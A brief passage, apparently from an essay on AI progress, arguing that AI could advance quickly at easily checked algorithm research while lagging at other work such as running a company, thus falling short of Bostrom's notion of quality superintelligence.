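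They also warn that AI might improve quickly at research on algorithms, where a computer can easily check results, without improving as much at other work. A fast mind could then become far better at making programs efficient without getting much better at, say, running a company. It would have gained new abilities but fall short of what Bostrom means by a quality superintelligence.
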